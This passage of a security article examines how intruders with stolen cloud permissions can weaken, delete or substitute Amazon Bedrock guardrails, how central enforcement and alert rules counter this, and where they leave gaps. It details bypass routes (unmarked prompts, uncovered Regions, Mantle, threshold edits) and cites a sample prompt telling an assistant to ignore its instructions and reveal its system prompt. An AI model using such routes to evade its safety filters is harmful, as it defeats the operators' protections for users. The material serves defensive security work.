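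This makes the pipeline a more valuable target. Other automation may also have update rights. For example, Cloud Custodian, a tool that applies a company's rules to its cloud resources, has an action for updating guardrails and needs update rights wherever a company uses that action.

Moving update rights into a pipeline is still an improvement for most companies. One pipeline is easier to guard than a dozen developers' keys, and an edit to a reviewed file leaves a history, unlike a direct edit to the draft. But the benefit disappears if developers keep their old update rights just in case, or if the author of a change can approve it. The pipeline that changes guardrails should also be separate from the one that deploys applications and access policies. If one pipeline does both, an intruder who takes it over could publish a weak version, point the mortgage assistant at it and change the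 policy that would have blocked that version.

Review also slows down legitimate work. Suppose the bank's guardrail mistakes questions about savings accounts for requests for investment advice, and its developers want to fix that the same afternoon. If every live application uses a numbered version, they can test a fix in the draft right away, and AWS provides a test window for comparing versions. Only publishing the change and moving applications to it need to wait for approval.

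The wait is longest for an application like the mortgage assistant, because someone must also update its access policy for every new guardrail version. The bank could avoid that step by accepting any numbered version, but then an intruder who can publish versions and change the application's settings would no longer need to change the policy. That may be reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but it is harder to justify for one that handles mortgage files.

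Delay is more serious when the bank needs to make a filter stricter, for example because users have found a way to extract personal data. An emergency role with update rights would help, if the bank keeps it inactive outside emergencies, alerts a second person whenever someone uses it and reviews the change afterwards. The change would still need to reach the applications on version 1, so the role's holder must also be able to publish a version, update the applications' settings and change the mortgage assistant's policy. The role would then combine nearly all the rights the bank had kept separate, making it the most attractive one for an intruder to steal.

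## March 2026: guardrail changes among eight attack paths in Amazon Bedrock

An intruder with a stolen Bedrock role may be able to do much more than edit guardrails. Eli Shparaga's March 2026 article in The Hacker News describes eight ways to attack a company through the service. His team at XM Cyber examined the logs, document collections, agents, guardrails and stored prompts around the models. Each path starts with a permission the intruder already holds, and none requires tampering with the model itself.

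### The eight paths

- **Prompt logs:** the intruder redirects the record of prompts to their own storage, or deletes parts of it.
- **Document sources:** they read a company's files directly from storage, or steal the credentials that Bedrock uses to reach services such as SharePoint.
- **Document indexes:** they use stored credentials to take over the database that a model searches.
- **Agents:** they rewrite an agent's instructions or give it a malicious tool.
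- **Agents' tools:** they leave the agent alone and change the code of a program it calls.
- **Flows:** they alter a preset sequence of steps so that it copies data elsewhere or skips an authorisation check.
- **Guardrails:** they weaken the filters or delete them.
- **Stored prompts:** they rewrite a template that several applications share.

Shparaga covers the guardrail path in only a few lines. Someone with update rights can lower thresholds or remove topic restrictions, which he says makes the model "significantly more susceptible to manipulation", and someone with deletion rights can remove the guardrail entirely.

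The guardrail path is probably the easiest of the eight for a thief who has only a developer's trial key. Five of the paths involve changing Bedrock's own settings for logs, agents, flows, guardrails and stored prompts. Of these settings, AWS's default policy for long-term API keys (April 2026 edition) lets the key change only guardrails. The policy also lets the key publish new guardrail versions and change tags, which could defeat a rule that protects live guardrails by their tag.

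### What XM Cyber tested

Shparaga calls the eight paths "validated" but does not describe the tests. The article, contributed by a commercial partner of The Hacker News, refers readers to XM Cyber's longer guide, *Building and Scaling Secure Agentic AI Applications in AWS Bedrock*, for the technical details. The guide's public summary lists guardrails as one of the subjects covered but contains no test results.

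The basic claim hardly needs an experiment, since AWS built the update operation to change filters. Deletion has been publicly tested at least once. In Prowler's *Bedrock's New API Keys*, a company engineer describes deleting a test guardrail using only a Bedrock API key.

Shparaga gives no evidence for the word "significantly". He doesn't say how many more harmful prompts got through a weakened guardrail, or which model it protected. He also leaves out the numbered versions of guardrails, which determine whether an edit reaches a live application. This omission is surprising because he does discuss versions of stored prompts and warns that an intruder could switch an application to a poisoned version.

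The effect of deletion is less certain than his description suggests. Requests that name a missing guardrail may fail, and AWS's *Delete your guardrail* tells customers to detach a guardrail before deleting it. But Trend Micro warns that an agent can keep the identifier of a deleted guardrail in its settings and run unprotected. It rates this as high risk and recommends checking both that the agent has a guardrail set and that the guardrail still exists. A company that relies on agents would do well to check what happens by deleting a guardrail in a test account.

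### What an altered guardrail can do

Shparaga mentions thresholds and topics, but the same update rights allow changes to every filter in the guardrail. The table shows the main effects, with the bank's chatbot as the example.

| Effect | Example | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker harm filters | Someone turns down the violence filter | The model's own refusals |
| Lost topic limits | Someone removes investment advice from the denied topics | Any instructions to the model that also forbid it |
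| Exposed personal data | Someone turns off the masking of home addresses | Limits on which files the chatbot can read |
| Weaker screening for prompt attacks | Someone switches off the prompt-attack filter | The model's resistance, and limits on what the application can do |
| Over-blocking | Someone adds a common word to the word filter | Complaints from customers, who will notice quickly |

A harm filter can be on but weak. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Bedrock estimates how confident it is that a text belongs to one of six harmful categories. The filter's strength determines how much confidence it needs before it acts, so a low-strength filter catches only the clearest cases. This wording could confuse an administrator who has used other services. According to *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, a comparison by Unit 42, the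 research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, services commonly call their strictest level "Low", meaning a low tolerance for risk.

Some edits are hard to spot in a list of settings. Bedrock has one setting for whether a filter is on and another for what it does when it finds something, so a filter can be on and block nothing. A denied topic has a name and a definition, so someone could keep the name "investment advice" and narrow the definition until it covers almost no real question. A reviewer needs to read the definition as well as check that the topic is there.

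Prompt-attack screening also depends on the application. An application that uses Bedrock's InvokeModel operations must mark which part of the prompt came from the user; otherwise, Bedrock does not screen the prompt for attacks, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A programmer who removes these marks in effect switches off the filter without changing the guardrail's settings.

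Attackers can use over-blocking to deliver malicious content as well as to disrupt an application. In the Trend Micro demonstration, Verma and Bharti made the guardrail block ordinary question words, so that almost any question would trigger the altered message, which contained a link to malware. A second version targeted an application that ran the model's answers as code. The altered message was itself code that exposed the application's credentials when run. Neither version required the model to produce anything harmful.

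An intruder could disrupt a service by turning every filter up to its strictest level, which a colleague might mistake for a security improvement. Unit 42 tested three cloud platforms at their strictest settings, and one blocked 131 of 1,000 harmless prompts, including 95 mathematics questions. The other two blocked one and six, so the damage would vary greatly between services.

### Settings that disappear by omission

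An update must restate the settings to be kept, and Bedrock's checks on the request are unlikely to catch an accidental omission. According to the AWS reference page, Bedrock requires only three fields in the body of an update: the guardrail's name and the two messages that users see when it blocks a prompt or an answer. Every group of filters is optional, so a request that leaves out the denied topics is valid even if the sender forgot them.

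Bedrock's reply to a guardrail update gives the guardrail's identifiers, the time of the update and the word "DRAFT", but doesn't list the filters that remain. The sender has to look up the guardrail afterwards to find out what the update did.

This mistake is more likely in a script than in the Bedrock console, where administrators edit each type of filter separately. For example, a script written before the bank added address masking might remove the masking every time it ran. The bank could prevent this by having the script read the current settings first and carry over any that shouldn't change.

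The same rule applies to attackers. Verma and Bharti's altered configuration specified new messages and a word list but no other filters. If the guardrail had any others, the edit probably removed them too, although Verma and Bharti don't mention this. An edit that appears only to add a blocked word could also remove the protection for personal data.

The pattern of the change is a weak clue to its cause. Accidentally leaving out part of a request tends to remove a whole group of settings, such as all the denied topics. It is less likely to lower one filter's strength for answers but not for prompts. However, an attacker could imitate an omission, and a careless administrator can lower a single filter on purpose, so an investigator would also need to check what else the same identity did around that time.

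### How many more harmful requests get through

Removing a guardrail raises the share of harmful requests that succeed from roughly (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*) to 1 − *r*, where *b* is the share of harmful requests that the guardrail stops and *r* is the share of the remaining requests that the model refuses.

Suppose *b* is 0.88 and *r* is 0.90. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the guardrail stops 880 and the model refuses 108 of the other 120, so 12 succeed, or 1.2%. Without the guardrail, all 1,000 reach the model, which answers 100, or 10%. An edit that only halved *b*, to 0.44, would let 5.6% through.

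These values are illustrative. The 0.88 figure echoes an AWS claim, reported in Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI*, that Bedrock's guardrails detect harmful multimodal content (such as text combined with images) with "up to 88% accuracy". That is a best case, and accuracy may also count harmless content that the filter correctly lets through, so it is not the same as the share of harmful requests stopped.

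Removing the guardrail multiplies the number of successful requests by 1/(1 − *b*), or about eight in this example, however often the model refuses, but the number of extra successes does depend on the model. For a rule that only the guardrail enforces, such as the bank's ban on investment advice, *r* may be close to zero, so the share of forbidden questions that get an answer would rise from 12% to nearly 100%.

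The calculation assumes that the filter and the model make mistakes independently, so the model refuses the same share of requests whether or not the filter would have stopped them. This may well be wrong. If the filter mostly catches crude requests that the model would refuse anyway, removing it does less harm. For example, the overall success rate rises to 2.1% if the model refuses 99% of the requests that the filter used to stop, and to 18.8% if it refuses 80% of them.

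Unit 42's tests, finished before 10 March 2025, allow a comparison with real filters. Unit 42 ran the same model on three platforms, which it did not name, with every safety filter at its strictest setting. It used 123 harmful prompts that had worked before, taken from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks. It tested the prompt filters and answer filters separately.

| Result for 123 harmful prompts | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
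|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts stopped by the input filter | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (92%) |
| Harmful answers with only the input filter on | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers with only the output filter on | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Prompts the model did not refuse by itself | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The model refused 109 of the 123 prompts without any filter, so *r* was about 0.89. The other 14 prompts, or 11%, would presumably have succeeded with no filters. With the input filters on, between 0% and 4% did. The example's rise from 1.2% to 10% is therefore plausible for a good filter, at least on prompts like these.

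With only the input filter on, the formula predicts about seven harmful answers on Platform 1 and one on each of the other two. Unit 42 found five on Platform 1 and none on the others. These numbers are too small to show whether the filter and the model fail independently, and Unit 42's counts are inconsistent. Its text gives 51 missed prompts for Platform 1, but 65 stopped out of 123 would leave 58. By Unit 42's count, 42 of those 51 used role-play, a disguise that might get past a model as well as a filter.

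The separate tests also suggest that an intruder would have done real damage on Platform 3 by turning off only the input filter. The input filter alone prevented every harmful answer, but the output filter alone let six through, even at full strength.

These figures can't be taken as measurements of Bedrock, because Unit 42 kept the platforms anonymous and both filters and models have changed since early 2025. Its prompts were also unusually difficult, because it had selected jailbreaks that had worked before. A model would probably refuse more than 89% of dangerous questions asked in plain words.

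The harm also depends on how long the edit lasts and how many people try to exploit it. In the first example, removing the guardrail lets 88 more of every 1,000 harmful requests succeed. A chatbot that receives 50 harmful requests a day would take 20 days to receive 1,000. If the chatbot uses a numbered version of the guardrail, editing the draft does not change how many requests succeed.

### Misuse or vulnerability

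Changing a guardrail in this way arguably doesn't exploit a flaw in Bedrock, because the customer gave someone permission to edit guardrails. A database administrator can similarly delete a company's records, and few people would call that a vulnerability in the database. AWS and Trend Micro concluded that the demonstration did not reveal a flaw in Bedrock, and Shparaga writes of attack vectors, not vulnerabilities.

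Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock* describes a flaw in Bedrock itself. In January 2026, a Sonrai researcher found that long-term API keys could bypass an organisation's service control policies on Mantle, a newer part of Bedrock for running models, so Bedrock allowed an action the researcher had explicitly forbidden. AWS fixed the fault the same month and said it had found no affected customers. By contrast, when an intruder uses stolen update rights to edit a guardrail, Bedrock is correctly following the customer's policy, so AWS has no comparable fault to fix.

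Verma and Bharti were able to put code in the message users see because Bedrock lets it contain any special character, which they call a "small design flaw". But an application that runs a guardrail's message as code has a more serious problem of its own, which its developers would have to fix.

Permission to edit a guardrail isn't always granted deliberately. Even specialists can overlook how much a ready-made policy allows. The Prowler engineer who deleted the test guardrail called the default key policy "a great, secure starting point" and thought the danger was that developers would replace it with full access. The policy may have been narrower then, but by April 2026 it included the right to delete any guardrail. Prowler's check for excessive permissions looks for administrator rights or full access to Bedrock, so a key with the default policy would presumably pass.

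AWS sometimes adds permissions to its ready-made policies, and customers who already have those policies also gain the new permissions without doing anything. The default key policy, created in June 2025, had reached its eighth version by April 2026. Adding a narrower policy to the key doesn't remove its existing permissions, so AWS's *Modify permissions for long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* tells customers to remove the default policy first.

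Overly permissive policies could let someone bypass a guardrail requirement without editing the guardrail, by substituting a laxer one from another account in the same organisation. Parizer and Peleg (2026), of the security company Varonis, described this technique in *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques* at the Troopers security conference. They recommend using IAM to require specific guardrails in live systems, which would block the substitution.

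The change is also hard to notice, which is a bigger concern than what to call it, because a customer who regards it as misuse of granted rights still has to find it. An intruder who also has rights over the prompt logs, the first path on Shparaga's list, could delete some of the evidence of what users asked afterwards.

Fixing this is mostly up to customers, who decide which permissions their people and programs keep. AWS could help by giving new keys a narrower policy. It is unlikely to remove guardrail rights from the current policy, because it says its services do not remove permissions from ready-made policies, to avoid breaking customers' existing access. A separate policy would avoid that problem, and AWS could model it on the one it introduced for Mantle in December 2025, which lets its holder run models and look up projects but not edit or delete guardrails.

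## April to June 2026: guardrails enforced across an organisation

On 3 April 2026, AWS released a feature that applies one centrally owned guardrail to model requests across many accounts, whether or not the requests specify it. A company that struggles to remove editing rights from every developer's key can use it to add a second guardrail that those keys can't edit. If an intruder weakens an application's own guardrail, the central one still checks the same prompts and answers.

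### A guardrail owned by the management account

Large AWS customers usually keep teams or products in separate accounts, grouped into an organisation with a management account at the top. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, an administrator in the management account can now write a Bedrock policy that names a guardrail. This policy is separate from the IAM policies that grant permissions. The administrator attaches it to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account, and every account below that point inherits it.

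AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* sets two conditions that help protect against poisoning. The guardrail must belong to the management account, and the policy must name a numbered version, not the working draft. An edit to the central draft therefore reaches the member accounts only if someone publishes it as a new version and updates the policy to name that version.

The condition key that AWS introduced in 2025 makes Bedrock refuse any request that doesn't name the approved guardrail, so applications that omit it stop working. Bedrock applies an enforced guardrail automatically. Sonrai Security's *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations* describes a test with a central guardrail that screened only for prompt attacks. The request named no guardrail and told the model to forget its previous instructions and supply a recipe for blueberry pie. Bedrock returned the central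 guardrail's refusal, and the usage figures show that the model processed none of the prompt.

An administrator can also enforce a guardrail within a single account, which suits a company with only one account or a department with its own rules. This setting also requires a numbered version of the guardrail. Each account can have at most one such configuration per Region (a geographical area where AWS runs its services), according to *AWS > Bedrock > Enforced Guardrail Configuration*, documentation from Turbot, which makes cloud management tools.

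AWS charges for each enforced guardrail, and the checks count towards the usage limits of the account that sends the request. A busy application could therefore hit its limits because of a guardrail its developers didn't choose. AWS advises customers to check those limits before they start.

### How several guardrails combine

A single request can now fall under three guardrails: the organisation's, the account's and the one specified in the request. Bedrock applies all three and, if they contain the same control at different settings, uses the strictest setting. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a January preview edition for the European Sovereign Cloud, explains this rule most fully. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) confirms that the released feature enforces the "union"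 of the guardrails.

The bank's staff assistant uses the working draft of a local guardrail. Suppose the bank now has a central guardrail as well, and an intruder with update rights in the assistant's account edits the local draft.

| Control | Local guardrail before the edit | Local guardrail after the edit | Central guardrail | What users get after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking of home addresses | On | Off | On | Addresses stay masked |
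| Violence filter | High | Off | Medium | A medium filter |
| Ban on investment advice | On | Removed | Not included | No ban |
| The word "account" | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

The central guardrail sets a minimum level of protection. Address masking remains fully in place and the violence filter partly so, but the ban on investment advice is lost because only the local guardrail contained it. The last row shows a different kind of attack, in which the local guardrail is changed to block too much. The central guardrail can't loosen it because the strictest setting applies, so the assistant will refuse ordinary questions until someone repairs the local guardrail.

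The loss in the second row depends on how much the medium filter catches. In the earlier calculation, removing the guardrail raised the share of harmful requests that succeed from 1.2% to 10%. If a medium filter stopped 60% of harmful requests instead of the full filter's 88%, the share would rise only to 4%. The 60% is illustrative, like the other figures.

A company has to decide how much to put in the central guardrail. Sonrai warns that aggressive filters often block legitimate content and that each application needs its own thresholds, so its sample guardrail contains only a prompt-attack filter at medium strength. That is a sensible baseline for an organisation with very different products, but if the bank copied it, the intruder's edit would expose home addresses because the central guardrail would not mask them. The bank could attach a fuller policy to the accounts that handle customer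 files and a lighter one to the rest.

Enforcement also makes deletion harder. According to the January preview edition, Bedrock by default blocks the deletion of any guardrail that an enforcement setting uses, so an intruder would have to remove the setting first. This doesn't protect a local guardrail that only an application specifies, so the intruder could still delete the staff assistant's guardrail.

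### Who can change the enforcement

Sonrai points out that anyone in an account who has permission to replace or delete its enforcement setting can undo account-level enforcement. The AmazonBedrockFullAccess policy includes both permissions, but a thief with only a developer's trial key couldn't switch off the enforced guardrail.

Organisation-level enforcement is harder to remove. Sonrai says an intruder would need access to the management account to undo it, even if the policy covers only one member account. Assuming the account compromised in November 2025 was an ordinary member, an intruder with administrator rights there, as in that attack, could remove the account's own enforcement but not the organisation's.

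According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, a delegated administrator, a member account that the company has authorised for the task, can create and attach these policies as well as the management account. The guardrail would still belong to the management account, so an attacker who took over the delegated account couldn't edit it. They could presumably detach the policy or switch it to an older, weaker version of the same guardrail. A company that delegates the task should protect that account about as carefully as the management account and set alerts for changes to the enforcement.

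The company can also have different people publish central guardrail versions and edit the Bedrock policy. Both groups would then have to act before a new version could weaken the filters in force. The company would still need to monitor the policy editors, since they can detach the policy or narrow what it covers without changing the guardrail.

### Requests and text that the central guardrail misses

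A Bedrock policy can list models to include and models to exclude, and Bedrock excludes any model on both lists. Embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it, need to be excluded because they don't support guardrails. According to the preview edition, requests to them fail under enforcement. Excluding a model that writes answers is riskier, because anyone allowed to use that model can then avoid the central guardrail, and the guardrail's own settings would show no change.

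The list of included models can leave a similar gap. An empty list, or the word "ALL", covers every model. If an administrator lists models by name, any model AWS adds later will be outside the policy until someone updates the list.

Administrators also choose how much of each prompt to check. The "comprehensive" setting checks everything, while "selective" checks only the parts the caller has marked. AWS calls comprehensive the safer default for companies that don't want to rely on callers to mark the right text. The selective setting leaves the same loophole as the condition key, since a caller can mark harmless text and leave the rest unmarked.

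Under the selective setting, if a caller marks no content for checking, Bedrock checks the whole conversation but none of the system prompt. AWS's sample policy uses this setting for system prompts, so an administrator who copies it would leave unmarked system prompts unchecked. That may be acceptable if only trusted developers write them, but less so if a thief with a stolen key can send requests directly, because the thief could put harmful instructions in an unmarked system prompt.

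Automated reasoning checks don't work in an enforced guardrail, so a company that needs them has to keep them in the application's own guardrail, where anyone with local update rights can remove them.

Enforcement also applies Region by Region. The bank needs a copy of the central guardrail in each Region it wants to cover, or a profile that lets one guardrail serve several Regions. Copies can end up with different settings, for example if someone tightens the filters in Virginia but forgets Oregon. A caller could also avoid the central guardrail by using an uncovered Region. Sonrai recommends a service control policy that blocks Bedrock in uncovered Regions, and its test request to one in Canada failed as intended. The policy must not block Regions to which Bedrock routes legitimate requests.

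Mantle, the newer part of Bedrock for running models, leaves a larger gap. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* compares Bedrock's two network addresses for model requests and lists guardrails as unsupported on the Mantle address, so an enforced guardrail presumably can't check requests sent there. The same page recommends the older address for new applications, but AWS's *Inference using Chat Completions API* recommends Mantle "whenever possible". A developer who followed the second page could unintentionally move an application outside the central guardrail.

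A thief could do this deliberately, since the default policy for long-term keys allows them to run models through Mantle. A company that relies on enforced guardrails would be safer denying access to Mantle across the organisation unless an application needs it. Sonrai Security found a flaw in such denials that lasted from 4 December 2025 to 26 January 2026, and AWS has since fixed it.

### When a mistake stops the models

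The most disruptive error is an incorrect or malformed identifier in the Bedrock policy. It causes all Bedrock requests across the target organisation to fail, according to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*. One typing mistake in the management account could take down the bank's chatbot, staff assistant and mortgage assistant together.

Missing permissions can have a similar effect. The identity that sends a request needs permission to apply the central guardrail, and the guardrail's sharing policy must also grant that identity access. AWS warns that Bedrock refuses the request if either is missing. An intruder who could edit the sharing policy might therefore shut down applications throughout the organisation by withdrawing their access to the guardrail, without changing any filters.

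Refusing requests is a safer failure than answering them unchecked. But it also pressures administrators to detach the policy to get the applications working again, which removes the central protection from every account the policy covered. The bank could instead keep a tested earlier copy of the policy and restore that.

AWS advises customers to attach a new policy to a few accounts first and test that those accounts can use the guardrail. After each change, an administrator should look up the effective policy for some of the affected accounts. The effective policy combines all the policies an account inherits, and it shows whether the change had the intended effect. It doesn't show whether the filters are good enough, so the bank would still need to send test prompts.

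### A permissive guardrail from another account

Sharing guardrails between accounts makes central enforcement possible, but it also gives an intruder more guardrails to choose from. In their June 2026 talk at Troopers, Parizer and Peleg gave the example of a company with a development account and a production account (which runs live applications) in the same organisation. Overly broad guardrail policies in both accounts allowed a permissive guardrail to be used in place of the secure one.

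The secure guardrail remains unchanged in such a case, so an administrator who inspects its settings will find nothing wrong. The administrator would have to check which guardrail the application's requests specify.

TROOPERS's conference abstract, *Novel attack techniques targeting the underlying infrastructure of Bedrock applications* (2026), describes a more serious result, in which someone in a development account reaches production data by abusing guardrails. According to the abstract, the talk will also show how attackers are "already exploiting" weak Bedrock security. The slides identify no real victim of the guardrail technique, so the case study is better evidence that the misconfiguration is dangerous than that attackers have used it.

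AWS's sharing options make it easy to write an overly broad policy. An owner can share a guardrail with the whole organisation or with particular groups of accounts, but AWS doesn't support a condition that names one other account. To share with a single account, the owner would have to put that account in its own group, and a busy developer may well share with the whole organisation instead.

Parizer and Peleg's remedy is to use IAM to enforce specific guardrails in production, which works however widely the development account shares its guardrails. The condition key can enforce them for direct model requests. A narrower sharing policy would also help, but the production account's administrators may not control what the development account shares.

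Organisation-level enforcement also limits the damage, because the enforced guardrail must come from the management account and a development guardrail can't take its place. Swapping the application's own guardrail would remove only the protections that the enforced one lacks.

### Checks without a stored guardrail

On 16 June 2026, AWS released InvokeGuardrailChecks, the operation that runs filters without a stored guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) explains that the operation is meant for agents, which may take dozens of steps to complete one request. Each step carries different risks. For example, a web page an agent has just read may contain malicious instructions, while the agent's final answer may contain personal data. A developer could create a separate guardrail for each step, but managing them across hundreds of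 agents would be a lot of work.

With the new operation, the application lists the checks it wants each time it sends text. It can request checks for harmful content, prompt attacks and 31 types of personal data. Bedrock only returns scores, so the application decides whether to block the text, mask part of it, ask a person to review it or allow it. The operation has no equivalent of a denied topic or a custom word list, so the bank couldn't use it to enforce its ban on investment advice.

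The application's code, rather than a stored guardrail, now sets which checks to run, what score is too high and what to do about it. Anyone who can change and deploy that code can weaken the protection. IAM can limit who runs the checks and from which network, but AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026) notes that the permission can't name a guardrail, because there isn't one. An access policy therefore can't require a fixed set of choices, as it could by requiring "version 1" of a stored guardrail.

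Scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so a tiny change to a threshold can let attacks through. AWS's sample code for agents stops a prompt attack that scores 0.8 or more. One of AWS's sample attacks, which tells a banking assistant to ignore its instructions and reveal its system prompt, scores 0.8. If someone raised the threshold to 0.81, that attack would pass, because only a score of 1 would trigger the guardrail. Raising the threshold from 0.61 to 0.8 would change nothing. A reviewer could easily misjudge either edit, so running a set of test prompts would be a better safeguard than reading the number.

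The checks can also run without protecting anyone. AWS's sample agent checks its tool results and final answer, but developers have to decide how to respond to the scores and add the code themselves. If a developer copied the sample without adding that code, the application would receive the scores and do nothing with them, though the logs might still show a check at every step.

Keeping these settings in code has two advantages. Many companies already require peer review and automatic tests before they deploy code, but may have no such routine for cloud settings. A thief with only a Bedrock API key also couldn't alter the thresholds. However, the central security team loses the single place where it could inspect the filters, and a company with a hundred agents may end up with a hundred sets of thresholds. AWS recommends stored guardrails for uniform enforcement and the new checks for individual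 steps.

The bank could use both, with an enforced guardrail for the agent's model requests and separate checks for the steps between them. If someone removed the separate checks, the enforced guardrail would still examine whatever the agent sent to a covered model, provided the policy used the comprehensive setting. It would not examine a customer record that the agent took from a database and sent straight to another program.

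## Mid-2026: detecting a changed guardrail and restoring it

Narrow permissions and enforced guardrails reduce the number of people who can weaken a filter, but someone must still be able to edit it, and an attacker may steal that person's key. AWS's CloudTrail log records guardrail edits by default, and by mid-2026 several security companies had published rules that turn those records into alerts. The rules detect that a guardrail has changed, but a company has to compare the settings or test the filter to find out whether the change made it weaker.

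### What the logs record

A CloudTrail entry shows who made a request, when, from which IP address and with what parameters, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. Customers can look up recent entries without setup. To keep entries longer, they have to set up a "trail", which copies them to storage.

An update restates the whole guardrail configuration, so its log entry should show the new settings without marking what changed. An investigator who finds an update with no denied topics can't tell from that entry whether the guardrail ever had any, so they also need the previous entry or an approved copy of the configuration. Editing a test guardrail in advance is a useful way to check how much of the request the log contains.

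CloudTrail also records that someone ran a model, but not what they asked. AWS describes an intrusion on 22 September 2025 in which someone stole a web application's credentials and used them to run a Bedrock model. The CloudTrail entry shows that the intruder sent 944 tokens and received 126. Only Bedrock's model invocation logs hold the full prompts and answers. AWS says nobody can recover the text if the customer had not already switched these logs on.

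Invocation logging is off by default, and customers set it up separately in each Region, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The September 2025 intruder signed in through AWS's Virginia Region but ran the model in Ohio, probably to avoid monitoring. A company that logs prompts only in its main Region would have no record of the prompts from such an intrusion. The logs also leave out requests sent through Mantle.

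CloudTrail can also record each guardrail check for an extra charge, though this is off by default too. Each entry lists the guardrail and version in the request and the filters that found something. These entries are the most direct evidence of which requests used a weakened copy, but they have gaps. If several guardrails checked the same text, the entry doesn't show which one produced which result. If only enforced guardrails applied, the entry shows "ENFORCED" in place of an identifier and version. The entries also can't show what a switched-off filter would have caught.

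### The public alert rules

An alert rule searches incoming log entries for a pattern and notifies the security team when it finds a match. Panther's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Updated or Deleted* (2025) has covered both updates and deletions since January 2025. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete GuardRails* covers only deletions. Elastic published its broader rule on 4 June 2026 and revised it on 25 September.

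Sigma is a shared format for alert rules, which companies can convert for the monitoring product they use. Marco Pedrinazzi of the security company InTheCyber wrote two Sigma rules dated 10 July 2026, *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Updated* and *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted*. Both have the status "experimental".

| Rule | What triggers it | Stated false positives | Attack category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk | Any attempt to delete a guardrail | Administrators replacing old guardrails, clearing up tests or consolidating controls | Disable or Modify Cloud Log (T1685.002) |
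| Elastic | A successful update or deletion of a guardrail or of an enforcement setting, unless the request came from Terraform | Engineers tuning or retiring guardrails | Disable or Modify Tools (T1562.001) |
| Sigma, updates (Pedrinazzi) | Any attempt to update a guardrail | Legitimate updates by authorised identities | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) |
| Sigma, deletions (Pedrinazzi) | Any attempt to delete a guardrail | Legitimate deletions by authorised identities | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) |

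None of these rules tests whether the new settings are weaker. Elastic's is called *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened*, but it also fires when someone makes a filter stricter. Elastic tells the investigator to read the logged request and work out which protections were removed. A rule that reads one log entry at a time can't compare the old and new settings, because the entry doesn't contain the old ones. It could still check the new settings against a fixed minimum, for example by raising an alert if the bank's ban on investment advice is missing.

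Splunk leaves the largest gap because the five rules in its *AWS Bedrock Security* cover deleted guardrails and deleted logging settings, but not guardrail updates. An intruder who turned off every filter but left the guardrail in place would not trigger any of the rules. The deletion rule is also off by default. Once enabled, it runs hourly and skips the most recent ten minutes, so an alert arrives between 10 and 70 minutes after the deletion.

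Elastic's rule has a smaller gap. Its description mentions "creating a new version to enforce a weakened configuration", but the search doesn't include the operation that publishes a version. If an intruder edits the bank's working draft on Monday and publishes it on Friday, only Monday's edit raises an alert. The rule also searches only Bedrock's own log entries, so it presumably misses changes to an organisation-wide Bedrock policy, which administrators make through a different AWS service.

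Elastic's rule fires only on successful requests, whereas the Splunk and Sigma rules also fire on refused ones. A refused attempt does no damage, but it may show that a thief is testing what a stolen key can do. *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, December 2024) reported that CloudTrail logged some failed Bedrock requests the same way as successful ones, which could cause false alarms in rules that depend on the difference.

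The categories come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American research organisation MITRE. On 28 April 2026, MITRE split a broad group of techniques called Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that T1562.001 became part of T1685 in that release. Elastic's guardrail rule still carried the old code in September, so it and the Sigma rules use different codes for the same technique.

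Splunk's choice of T1685.002 is harder to justify, because MITRE ATT&CK defines that technique as tampering with cloud logs to limit what they collect, and a guardrail is a filter, not a log. The label doesn't affect whether the rule fires, but a team that sorts its alerts by category would find a deleted guardrail among the logging problems.

### How many alerts matter

Most guardrail edits are routine. As an illustration, suppose a company makes 200 legitimate updates a year, an intruder makes one, and each alert takes 15 minutes to review. A rule that fires on every update would raise 201 alerts, only one of them for the intruder's change. The security team would spend about 50 hours a year reviewing them, and might stop reading closely by the hundredth harmless alert.

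Now suppose that 190 of the legitimate updates come from the deployment pipeline's role, and the company exempts that role. The rule raises 11 alerts, one of which is the attack. The team can review them all properly in less than three hours a year. However, if the intruder makes the change through the deployment role, the rule raises only the ten harmless alerts and misses the attack.

Elastic's September revision makes a similar trade-off for every customer who installs it. It ignores requests from software that identifies itself as Terraform, a widely used tool for deploying cloud settings from files. The software supplies that name itself, so the name doesn't prove that the request came through the company's pipeline. The request could equally have come from Terraform on a developer's laptop, or from another program using the same name. Exempting one named role is safer because AWS verifies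 the role's credentials.

The company could also monitor the deployment role and automatically match each of its updates to an approved change. If clerical errors left five of the 190 updates unmatched, the team would get 16 alerts, including one for an intruder who had stolen the role's credentials. An intruder who got a bad change approved, or altered the approved files, would still go undetected.

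An alert could instead compare the old and new settings and fire only when the new ones are looser. If 40 of the 200 legitimate updates loosened something, this alert would fire 41 times without any exemptions. "Looser" is easy to define for a filter's strength but hard to define for a reworded denied topic. The alert would also miss an intruder who made the filters too strict.

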